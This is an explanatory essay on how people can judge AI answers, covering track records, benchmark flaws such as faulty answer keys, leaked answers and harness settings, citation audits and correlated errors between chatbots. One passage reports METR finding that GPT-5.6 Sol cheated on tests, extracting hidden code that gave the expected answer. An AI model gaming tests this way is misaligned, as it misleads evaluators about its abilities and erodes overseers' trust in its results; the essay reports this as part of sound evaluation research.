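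All this arithmetic assumes random selection, but people rarely choose claims at random and tend to check the ones that are easy to check. The patient can confirm a drug's manufacturer or an article's title in seconds, but not whether her dose is dangerous. If 12 of the 20 claims are easy to check and both false ones are among the other eight, she will find no errors even if she checks all 12.

Errors are probably more common among claims that are hard to check, because widely stated facts tend to be both the easiest to check and the ones a model has seen most often in training. If 2% of the easy claims and 20% of the hard ones are wrong, a user who checks thirty easy claims will find no errors more than half the time. She might then conclude that the system is wrong less than 10% of the time, but that would be true only of the easy claims, which she didn't need much help with.

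A patient who asks an AI system about her tablets could number the claims in its reply and roll a die to choose which to check. This stops her from favoring the easy ones, but she will sometimes draw a claim she can't test, and if she skips it and rolls again, her result covers only the claims she can test. For a single decision, it may be better to check only the claim that would do the most harm if it were false. That would tell her little about the system in general, but if she is deciding whether to take the tablets, calling a pharmacist about that one claim would help her more than confirming a dozen brand names.

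### Which group a question belongs to

A long track record avoids the problem of small samples, but its average may not apply to the question a user is asking. A system that is right on 98% of easy questions and 58% of hard ones would average 90% if four fifths of the questions were easy. A user with an easy question should expect it to be right more than 90% of the time, while a user with a hard yes-or-no question should treat its answer as not much better than a coin toss.

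Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. Every question belongs to many groups, and the system may have a different success rate in each. The patient's question is about medicines, drug interactions, Paxlovid, and a woman of her age and kidney function. The narrower groups resemble her case more closely but contain fewer scored answers. Even if the system has answered all ten past questions of a narrow kind correctly, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is still 26%.

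Her own experience can mislead her in the same way. The system would get twenty easy questions right in a row about two thirds of the time, but it would almost never do so on hard ones. Such a run is therefore strong evidence that she has been asking easy questions, and it gives her no reason to expect better than 58% accuracy on the hard ones.

To use the right figure, the patient has to know which group her question is in, and that may itself take expertise. A pharmacist who sees the word "ritonavir" knows the question needs care, but to the patient, "can I take these two together?" looks the same whichever two drugs she means. If she is 70% sure that her question is an easy one, her confidence in the answer should be 86%, but she has no basis for the 70%.

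Hidden groups also weaken agreement as evidence. Suppose two systems have this same uneven record, and their errors are independent within each group. Across all yes-or-no questions, when one is wrong the other is wrong about 36% of the time, although each averages only 10% errors. This happens without any copying, because both make more errors on the same questions. When they agree on a hard question, they are right 66% of the time. A user who knew only their averages and assumed independence would estimate 99%.

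### Formal models of choosing whom to trust

Several philosophers have built mathematical models of people who choose experts by their records. Huang's *Track Records* compares two of them, one by Gerhard Schurz (2012) and one by Herrmann (2022), in which a complete novice weighs advisers by past success. Schurz's novice imitates the best performer so far, or a weighted mixture of the best few. Herrmann borrows a method from machine learning and recommends it for political decisions. In both models, the novice can at best do as well as the best adviser. If the best chatbot is right 58% of the time on hard questions, a novice who imitates it perfectly will also be right 58% of the time.

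Huang's own model is designed to test whether good records lead a whole community to its real experts. Its agents are more like scientists than patients, because each tries to work out for itself how often a coin lands heads, choosing among six possibilities from never to always. Every agent tosses the coin once a round and updates its beliefs, some with more random error than others. It then mixes its own conclusion with the average opinion of the agents who have the best records. Agents differ in how much weight they give that average and in whether they listen to the top 5% or the top half. An agent's record consists of its scored predictions of the next toss, and every agent can see all the records. Huang calls a community's ability to recognise its most accurate members meta-expertise, and measures it by the correlation between agents' standing and the accuracy of their beliefs.

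Over 600 simulation runs of 100 rounds each, agents who judged one another without adopting one another's opinions became steadily better at recognising which agents were accurate. When they also adopted the top performers' opinions, their beliefs became less accurate on average, and the correlation between judged and actual accuracy was much weaker. Huang's explanation is that some agents build good records early through luck and others copy them. Opinions then converge, and track records can no longer distinguish between agents who all predict nearly the same thing.

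Accuracy improved greatly in the simulation when agents waited until the 51st round before listening to anyone. It improved only modestly when half of them chose their informants at random, because those agents sometimes listened to poor performers. Neither rule is easy to apply outside a simulation, since track records are often short and each person does better by being selective.

The weaker correlation is partly harmless, because finding the best agent matters less when they all hold similar beliefs. The drop in accuracy is more worrying, but it depends on the set-up. Huang shows this by comparison with a more hopeful model by Bruner and Holman (2022), in which agents learn by trial and error whom to consult, and how many. Unreliable agents end up listening to reliable ones, who mostly observe for themselves. The learning is slow, so an early lucky streak is less likely to determine whom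 agents consult. The nearest parallel in AI would be developers training new models on an early leader's output. The models would then agree more, and their track records would be a weaker guide to which to trust.

Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, object that work in Goldman's tradition assumes capable, unbiased novices. They model an honest, competent expert who must address a mixed public with one message. Novices differ in their ability to follow a complex argument and to recognise a good source. The expert can send a complex, accurate message, which some won't understand, or a simple, inaccurate one, which the better reasoners will see through. They conclude that the right choice depends on who is listening, using mask advice during the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. A chatbot can avoid part of this dilemma by wording its answer differently for each user, but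 a user who can't recognise a good source will misjudge it however it is worded.

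## Benchmark tests of AI systems

Few non-experts have time to compile a track record for a chatbot, but professional testers have compiled many using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems, usually by the percentage of tasks a system gets right. Developers announce these scores when they release a model, so benchmark scores are the track records that the public hears about.

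SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, is a typical case. Its 500 problems come from requests to fix or improve 12 public software projects. The model receives the text of a request and the code as it was before a programmer dealt with the request, and writes its own solution. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed, while the other checks that the rest of the software still works. A problem counts as solved only if the model's code passes every test. A score of 80% means the model solved 400 problems, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

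A benchmark score is relevant to a user's own question only if the tasks resemble that question, the answer key is correct, and the answers were not in the model's training data. The testers must also have used the same version of the model as she does, with the same settings. Prominent benchmarks have recently fallen short on all of these conditions.

### Wrong answer keys

The word "Verified" refers to a 2024 review in which three software engineers independently checked each problem. OpenAI, which organised that review, later had at least six engineers re-examine each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws. Some tests required details that the request never mentioned. One rejected any solution without a function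 called "get_annotation", a name the programmer would have had to guess. Other tests checked for work that was not requested. In one case, the request described one fault, but the tests also checked whether two others had been fixed.

Of the problems that o3 often failed, 59.4% had faults. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A programmer who solved all the others would score about 84%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so faults in the test may account for much of its apparent room for improvement.

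OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Engineers counted 249 broken tasks, and an AI-assisted review counted 200. Some tests were again too strict, but others were so lax that incomplete solutions could pass. The best pass rate had meanwhile risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, at most 482 tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 that they thought were broken. Some of those solutions may have been good, but the score doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

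Even answer keys written by specialists can contain many errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a set of problems that typically take a researcher several hours. In May 2026 its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June it released a new version after finding errors in 42% of all the problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrections and 12 removals.

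*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, by backlist, which draws on Epoch's posts, reports that the corrections raised models' scores but left their rankings broadly similar. This makes sense because an error in the answer key usually takes the same points from every good model. A flawed key may therefore matter little to someone choosing between two models, but it can badly distort the measure of how often a model is right, which people need when deciding whether to believe its answer.

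### Leaked answers and cheating

A model trained on a benchmark's answers resembles a student who has seen the exam paper, a problem researchers call contamination. The software projects used in SWE-bench Verified and the human programmers' solutions are public. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them needed a setting called "edit_only", which the request did not explicitly mention. The model's reasoning text showed that it had information about the setting from a later release of the software.

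OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced original solutions or exact details of the requests for some problems. Gemini gave the wording of one request and the solution, with line numbers, when GPT-5 had supplied only the problem's identifier. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have given hints, so another AI model checked the strongest cases for hints. The experiment is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems before. But OpenAI does not report how much of any model's score came from memory, so readers can't adjust the scores for it.

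Leakage, when a benchmark's answers appear in a model's training data, matters because a user's problem probably has no published solution. Recalling the answer to an old programming request is little evidence that a model can find the fault in the user's spreadsheet.

Benchmark publishers can reduce the risk by keeping questions secret. Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. But OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find errors like the ones Epoch corrected.

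A model can also get credit without solving the task or remembering the answer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these estimates reliable.

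### Versions and settings

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. To play them, a model needs a harness, software that sends it the state of the game and carries out its moves. The choice of harness can greatly change the model's score.

GPT-5.6 Sol at first did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The official harness, the software that runs the test, discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest moves when the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it.

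OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize, which publishes the benchmark, later found an even larger gap. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's newer model on a different, semi-private set of games. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the "provider adapter" uses OpenAI's own memory features.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
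|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize says that the standard harness compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Both are reasonable to measure, but comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. Many news reports did this when they set Astra's 99.9%, obtained with the adapter, against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, obtained with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the site's own coverage made the same comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

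OpenAI says that ChatGPT uses the settings OpenAI recommends, so the adapter's results may be closer to what a ChatGPT user gets. But a patient asking about her medication would rarely know how much reasoning effort the app applies to her question, or that it matters.

Two scores can also come from different tests with the same name. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch runs 484 of the 500 problems and that in February 2026 it substantially changed its harness, the software that runs the test. A user's current model may also have no score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement as of its last recorded update, in May 2026.

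### How often a model must succeed

METR's measure, the time horizon, shows how much a result depends on the success rate that testers require. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, which mainly involve software, and records how long they take. It runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

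Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model should succeed half the time. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). A small β means a slow decline, which puts the 80% horizon far below the 50% horizon.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* takes these figures from METR's data file:

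| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Opus 4.6 has a much longer time horizon than Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50% success but a shorter one at 80%. The uncertainty ranges overlap too much for either ordering to be secure, but the two columns give very different impressions of the models. Extrapolating the same curves to 95% success gives horizons of about 5 minutes for Opus 4.6 and 18 minutes for Gemini. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even 99% success might be too low for advice about medicines.

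A model's measured horizon can also change without any change to the model. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and changed some of the old ones. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR (2026) reports that later correcting a mistake in the curve-fitting cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

In a METR (2026) article, one of the method's main developers complains that people overstate its precision and mistake the horizon for the length of time an AI can work alone. The horizon measures how much human labour the model can replace at a given success rate, and the model usually finishes the work much faster than a person would. Metavert also treats the horizon as the time an AI can work alone when it introduces the measure, though its figures are useful.

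### From test tasks to real ones

A benchmark is valid if it measures the ability people think it measures. Even a test with perfect answer keys and no leaks can be invalid. METR (2026) asked maintainers of software projects to judge AI-written code that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and they would have rejected about half of it. Their acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated score, according to The Decoder, and many rejections were for basic functional errors as well as style. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do, but it does show that passing the tests didn't guarantee usable code.

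A programming test is very different from a question about the heart drug verapamil. AI capability is uneven, or jagged, so a system can succeed at hard tasks and fail at others that look easier to people. METR expects time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long they take human experts, to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

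Capability is uneven even among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, meaning that it was expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take experts that long. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A user with a task of that length therefore can't assume that each attempt has an even chance of success. If the model always fails at her task, trying again won't help, and she can't tell from the task's length whether this is the case.

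GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games designed for ordinary people to solve, even though OpenAI says the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. Part of this mismatch came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. The gap between the model and people is also smaller than the 7.8% score suggests. ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, but the scoring rewards players for using few moves, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored only 48% on the public set. With its memory restored, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on that set, about 10 percentage points lower.

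GPT-6 Astra soon closed most of the remaining gap. With the provider adapter, it used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. However, designers of tests like ARC-AGI-3 look for tasks that people can do and models can't, which gives developers a reason to work on those tasks. Closing a well-known gap is therefore weak evidence that unpublicised gaps have closed, and models' remaining failures may still not match what people find difficult. Oddly, with the standard harness, Astra did worse at low reasoning effort than with none. Experiments on people are needed to find out whether users can foresee such failures.

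### Confidence and guessing

An uneven system would be much safer to use if it flagged its doubtful answers, but most benchmarks give developers little reason to build one that does. Under Epoch's instructions for FrontierMath, a wrong answer and a blank one both score zero. This is reasonable for finding out which problems a model can solve, but it creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues blame for confident falsehoods.

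In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, one model answers everything and gets 80 right. A second model declines 25 questions and gets 73 of the other 75 right. The usual scoring gives one point for each correct answer, so the first model wins, 80 to 73. If the test also deducted three points for each wrong answer, the second would win, 67 to 20, and guessing would raise a model's expected score only when it was more than 75% sure. A patient would be far better off with the second model, because its answers are wrong less than 3% of the time, compared with 20% for the first.

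To measure calibration, testers ask a model how sure it is, group its answers by stated confidence, and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. If a model claims 90% confidence on a hundred answers and 75 of them are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The scores for SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 don't take stated confidence into account, so a model could top all three and still be badly calibrated. The earlier evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated concerns multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. It may not apply to a patient who asks an open question and gets four paragraphs back, especially if the chatbot gives no probability.

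Good calibration on average would not be enough for her either, because she needs confidence that falls as the chance of error rises on questions like hers. The uneven system, which scores 98% on easy questions, 58% on hard ones and 90% on average, would be perfectly calibrated overall if it reported 90% confidence in every answer. But it would be overconfident by 32 points on hard questions, and users could not tell from its confidence which kind of question they had asked.

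### Rankings by users' votes

Some rankings avoid answer keys by asking ordinary users which answer they prefer. On the website LMArena, a user types in any question, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. Statisticians can turn such votes into ratings with a formula like the one for chess players:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them, not counting ties. People ask their own new questions, so leaked answers are less of a problem and the tasks are closer to everyday use.

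Many voters ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to judge accuracy. They can judge whether a reply is clear, polite and the right length, and sometimes whether it works, as with a recipe or a formula. If the question is about a drug interaction, most would be voting on style, and raters' usual preference for confident answers could decide the result.

A rough calculation suggests how strong this effect could be. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and another 70%, with independent errors, but the less accurate model writes more attractively. Voters who can check the answers choose the correct one when only one is correct. In all other cases, 60% of voters choose the more attractive answer. If voters can check a fifth of the questions, the less accurate model wins about 57% of the votes. The more accurate model would win most of the votes only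 if they could check about three quarters of the questions. A million more votes would make the ranking more precise without changing the order.

Developers could also benefit from luck if a ranking site let them test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Suppose a developer entered ten equally good versions, and chance typically moved each rating by 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings would be about 15 points too high on average. An equally good system from a rival that entered only one version would seem worse.

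Votes on a medical answer come mostly from other novices, unlike the expert appraisals on Goldman's list, so they are evidence of accuracy only to the extent that some voters could check the answer. A ranking based only on pharmacists' votes on drug questions would be much more useful to the patient. The overall ranking can still help her find a chatbot that explains things clearly, but she needs some other reason to believe the explanation.

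## Audits of citations, shared errors and stated reasoning

A benchmark score averages over many questions, but a user usually has a single reply to judge. She can check it without expertise by opening the sources it cites, putting her question to a second chatbot, or reading the reasoning that some systems display. Researchers have measured how well each of these checks works.

### Cited sources

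A citation exists if there is a document with the stated title, authors or web address. It is relevant if the document deals with the subject of the claim. It supports the claim if a reader would agree that, according to the document, the claim is true. A real article on Paxlovid's side effects that never mentions verapamil would be relevant to the claim that the two drugs don't interact, but would not support it.

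*When fluency outpaces provenance* adds the question of whether a source is adequate for the user's purpose. That depends on the study's design, its age and the people it covered. A trial in healthy volunteers might support the chatbot's sentence and still be a poor guide for someone with bad kidneys. The patient has to read the source to check whether it supports the sentence, and judging whether it is adequate usually takes expertise she lacks.

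*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) was an early audit of four systems that write answers with links: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Each system was given 1,450 questions, including old Google searches, new posts on a Reddit forum and essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four people then compared the answers with the cited pages. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). Both measures are necessary because a system could get high recall by citing every page on the internet after every sentence.

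One answer claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet outside the solar system. It cited a NASA page, which reported that researchers had confirmed an exoplanet with the telescope for the first time. A reader who saw the NASA address and the word "exoplanet" could easily have assumed that the page supported the claim.

Liu and colleagues also found that answers people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. A correlation that strong probably comes from comparing the averages of the four systems, so it is weak evidence about individual answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that some systems copied closely from the pages they cited, which kept the citations accurate but filled the answers with material the user hadn't asked for.

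*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 common medical questions. A program called SourceCheckup checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources to see whether the source supported the statement, and doctors' independent assessments backed up its results. Between 50% and 90% of the replies were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even with GPT-4o using web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the replies contained at least one such statement.

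Those last two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in the same replies. If they were spread at random, a reply with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time, yet slightly more than half of the replies were. A user who finds one bad citation therefore has some reason to distrust the others in the same reply. The bad citation doesn't show that the claim is false, though. SourceCheckup measured only whether sources supported the statements, and a true claim can have a useless citation, while a web page that supports a claim can be wrong.

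Web search has been better at preventing invented links than unsupported statements. Stanford HAI reports that in an earlier version of the project, four of five models produced many invalid web addresses. The fifth, which searched the web before answering, did not, but up to 30% of its statements were still unsupported.

Newer models still get references wrong. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared references that the model gave for orthopaedic guidelines with PubMed, a database of medical articles, and found that 49.34% matched in every detail. The study counted small typing errors as failures, though a reader could often find the article anyway. The figure is therefore not quite an upper bound on reliable citations, although the study treats it as one because an accurate reference may not support the claim.

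Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without web access on 1,042 legal questions. On a sample of 350, they used an AI judge, which they had validated against legal experts, to check the laws and rulings the models cited. About half were correct, and the rest were the wrong ones or did not exist. Models whose answers seemed more to the point were also less often correct, similar to what Liu and colleagues found about helpfulness. With only 15 models, that pattern could be due to chance.

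For news, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the largest audit. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes how 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Their journalists rated more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* gives the main results:

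- 45% of answers had at least one significant problem
- 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions
- 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming each of the four supplied a quarter of the answers, so the choice of assistant made a large difference. The EBU and BBC say results have improved since an earlier BBC study, but that the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The raters worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for audiences, which may have made them strict, but they were also well placed to notice when an answer misreported their own stories.

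Published articles can contain invented references too. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) describes an audit, published in *The Lancet*, of 97.1 million references in biomedical papers from 2023 to early 2026. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references, and the rate rose more than twelvefold over the period. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the auditors counted a reference as fabricated if they could not find it in any of four databases. Overall, about one reference in 24,000 was fabricated, so a patient who has found a real article has little reason to worry that its references are invented.

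### A second AI's answer

Agreement between two chatbots is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | Same wrong answer, measured |
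|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Nearly every pair of models was above the random rate. Pairs of more accurate models had higher rates, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for features the models shared, such as the company that made them.

These figures leave out how often the second model is wrong when the first one is, which a user also needs to know. Suppose two chatbots are each right 80% of the time, and when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, as on Helm, an answer they agree on is right about 92% of the time. If their errors were independent and the three wrong options were equally likely, it would be right about 98% of the time. The second opinion still helps, but answers they agree on are wrong about four times as often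 as a user would expect if she assumed independence.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a different way. They started from a formula that other researchers had used to compare image-recognition programs with people:

similarity = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

Overlap is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected overlap is 82%. If their actual overlap is 91%, it exceeds the expected figure by 9 points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues changed the formula so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. They also used the probability that each model gives to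 every option, since two models can choose the same option with very different confidence. In their measure, CAPA, zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

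Faulty answer keys might explain some of these shared errors. If the key is wrong, good models will tend to give the same correct answer, and the test will record it as a shared mistake. One tax question in the Colombian benchmark had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and only one of the 15 models chose the answer marked correct. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all missed the same 160 questions in a set of more than 12,000, and on some of these every model chose the same wrong option. I would want someone to recheck the key on those questions before counting the models' answers as misconceptions.

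Shared errors also limit what a user gains by asking many systems. When models failed a multiple-choice question in the Colombian test, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure seems to be the share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong answer. That share is bound to be high when only one or two models fail, so the figure isn't comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help.

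Majority voting can still help a user who doesn't know which model is best. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, and the vote beat all but four of them. If their errors had been independent, a majority of 15 such models would have been right about 98% of the time, so overlapping errors made the vote much less accurate. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a novice would have had no way to tell which one.

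Disagreement between models can be more useful than agreement. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) ran programs written by several models on the same inputs and compared their outputs. When all the programs behaved identically, they passed the hidden tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when their behavior differed. Disagreement between chatbots is therefore a good reason to stop and call the pharmacist, although results for drug questions may differ from those for programming tasks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) explains that a second model can help catch errors that the first model's confidence doesn't reveal, because the first may be confident in a wrong answer that the second rates as unlikely.

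A user might check a chatbot's answer by pasting it into a second chatbot and asking whether it is right. Goel and colleagues tested this by having nine models judge free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A large model from the developer Qwen marked a much smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a model from Meta as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Meta model 51%. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge approves a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake. They also underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks down a right answer when it gets the question wrong itself. The user is probably better off asking the second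 chatbot the original question without showing it the first answer.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known, and found that the three models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It names shared training data as a likely cause. Developers train their models on much of the same public internet, so a misconception that is common online can end up in all of them. The paper also suggests that training on people's ratings pushes models towards similar habits, and that the models have similar designs.

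Those correlations are less alarming than they look, because each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Three forecasters who independently answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

Models can also share components, because a company may build a new model on top of an old one or on one that another company has published. Meta's Llama 3.2 vision model, built on one of its text models, gave the same wrong answer as a related text model 97% of the time when both were wrong. Across the HuggingFace leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that this rate was about 8 percentage points higher for models with the same basic design and about 7 points higher for models from the same company. These differences are fairly small next to a typical rate of around 40%, so choosing chatbots from different companies helps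 only a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that counting companies or model families can exaggerate how varied a group of models is.

A developer can also train one model on another's answers, a practice called distillation, and the new model may then learn the old one's mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep distillation from affecting their results. But a developer can also distill another company's model, and outsiders can seldom tell when this has happened. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

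Nobody yet knows how much each cause contributes. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar errors was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which fits the suggestion about post-training. They say that to establish causes, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

### Asking the same chatbot again

A user with only one chatbot can repeat her question, but this gives her less new information than asking another system. In *LLMs as a Jury*, the correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models of the same family and 0.47 for models of different families. Voting among one model's answers stopped improving accuracy after about eight attempts.

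*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent forecasters. Its figures fit a standard formula, in which N is the number of forecasters and r the correlation between their errors:

equivalent number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Ten copies of one model, with a correlation of about 0.68, are worth roughly 1.4 independent forecasters. If the formula also held for models of different families, with their correlation of 0.47, ten of them would be worth about 1.9, and no number of them would be worth more than 2.1.

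Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether answers a model gives consistently are more likely to be right. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computing course sent hard science and mathematics questions to models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, asking each question 50 times. More frequent answers were more likely to be correct, but the relationship was weak, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. It was generally stronger for the mathematics problems, which each had a thousand possible answers, than for the science questions, which each had four.

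GPT-4.1, the largest model, was also the most consistent. It gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on about three quarters of the science questions. Its majority answer was right on 52% of those questions, compared with 48% of all the science questions, so consistency was almost no help in judging whether an answer was correct. Consistency was a better guide for a smaller model that reasoned step by step, whose accuracy rose from 58% overall to 72% on questions it answered consistently. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, but Ding reran part of the test with a fixed prompt and version and got a similar result. Newer models may behave differently.

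Repeating a question within one conversation creates another problem, because the model's input includes everything already said. A 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*, by Jordan Rodriguez, Zachary Hansen and colleagues at the University of Arizona, tested this with 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", repeating some of them up to 50 times in the same chat. Financial Express reports that GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 at first but accepted 18 after 50 repetitions. In 34 of the 100 sequences, it switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same claim.

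The other six models did much better, accepting false statements at rates from 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3% for GPT-3.5. Kelley, in *Study*, the university's own account, adds that all seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics, where a novice would have the most trouble noticing the mistake. When the researchers showed four of the models their mistaken replies in new conversations, those models corrected every one. All seven models are now old. The researchers also repeated false claims to them, which is different from asking a neutral question several times.

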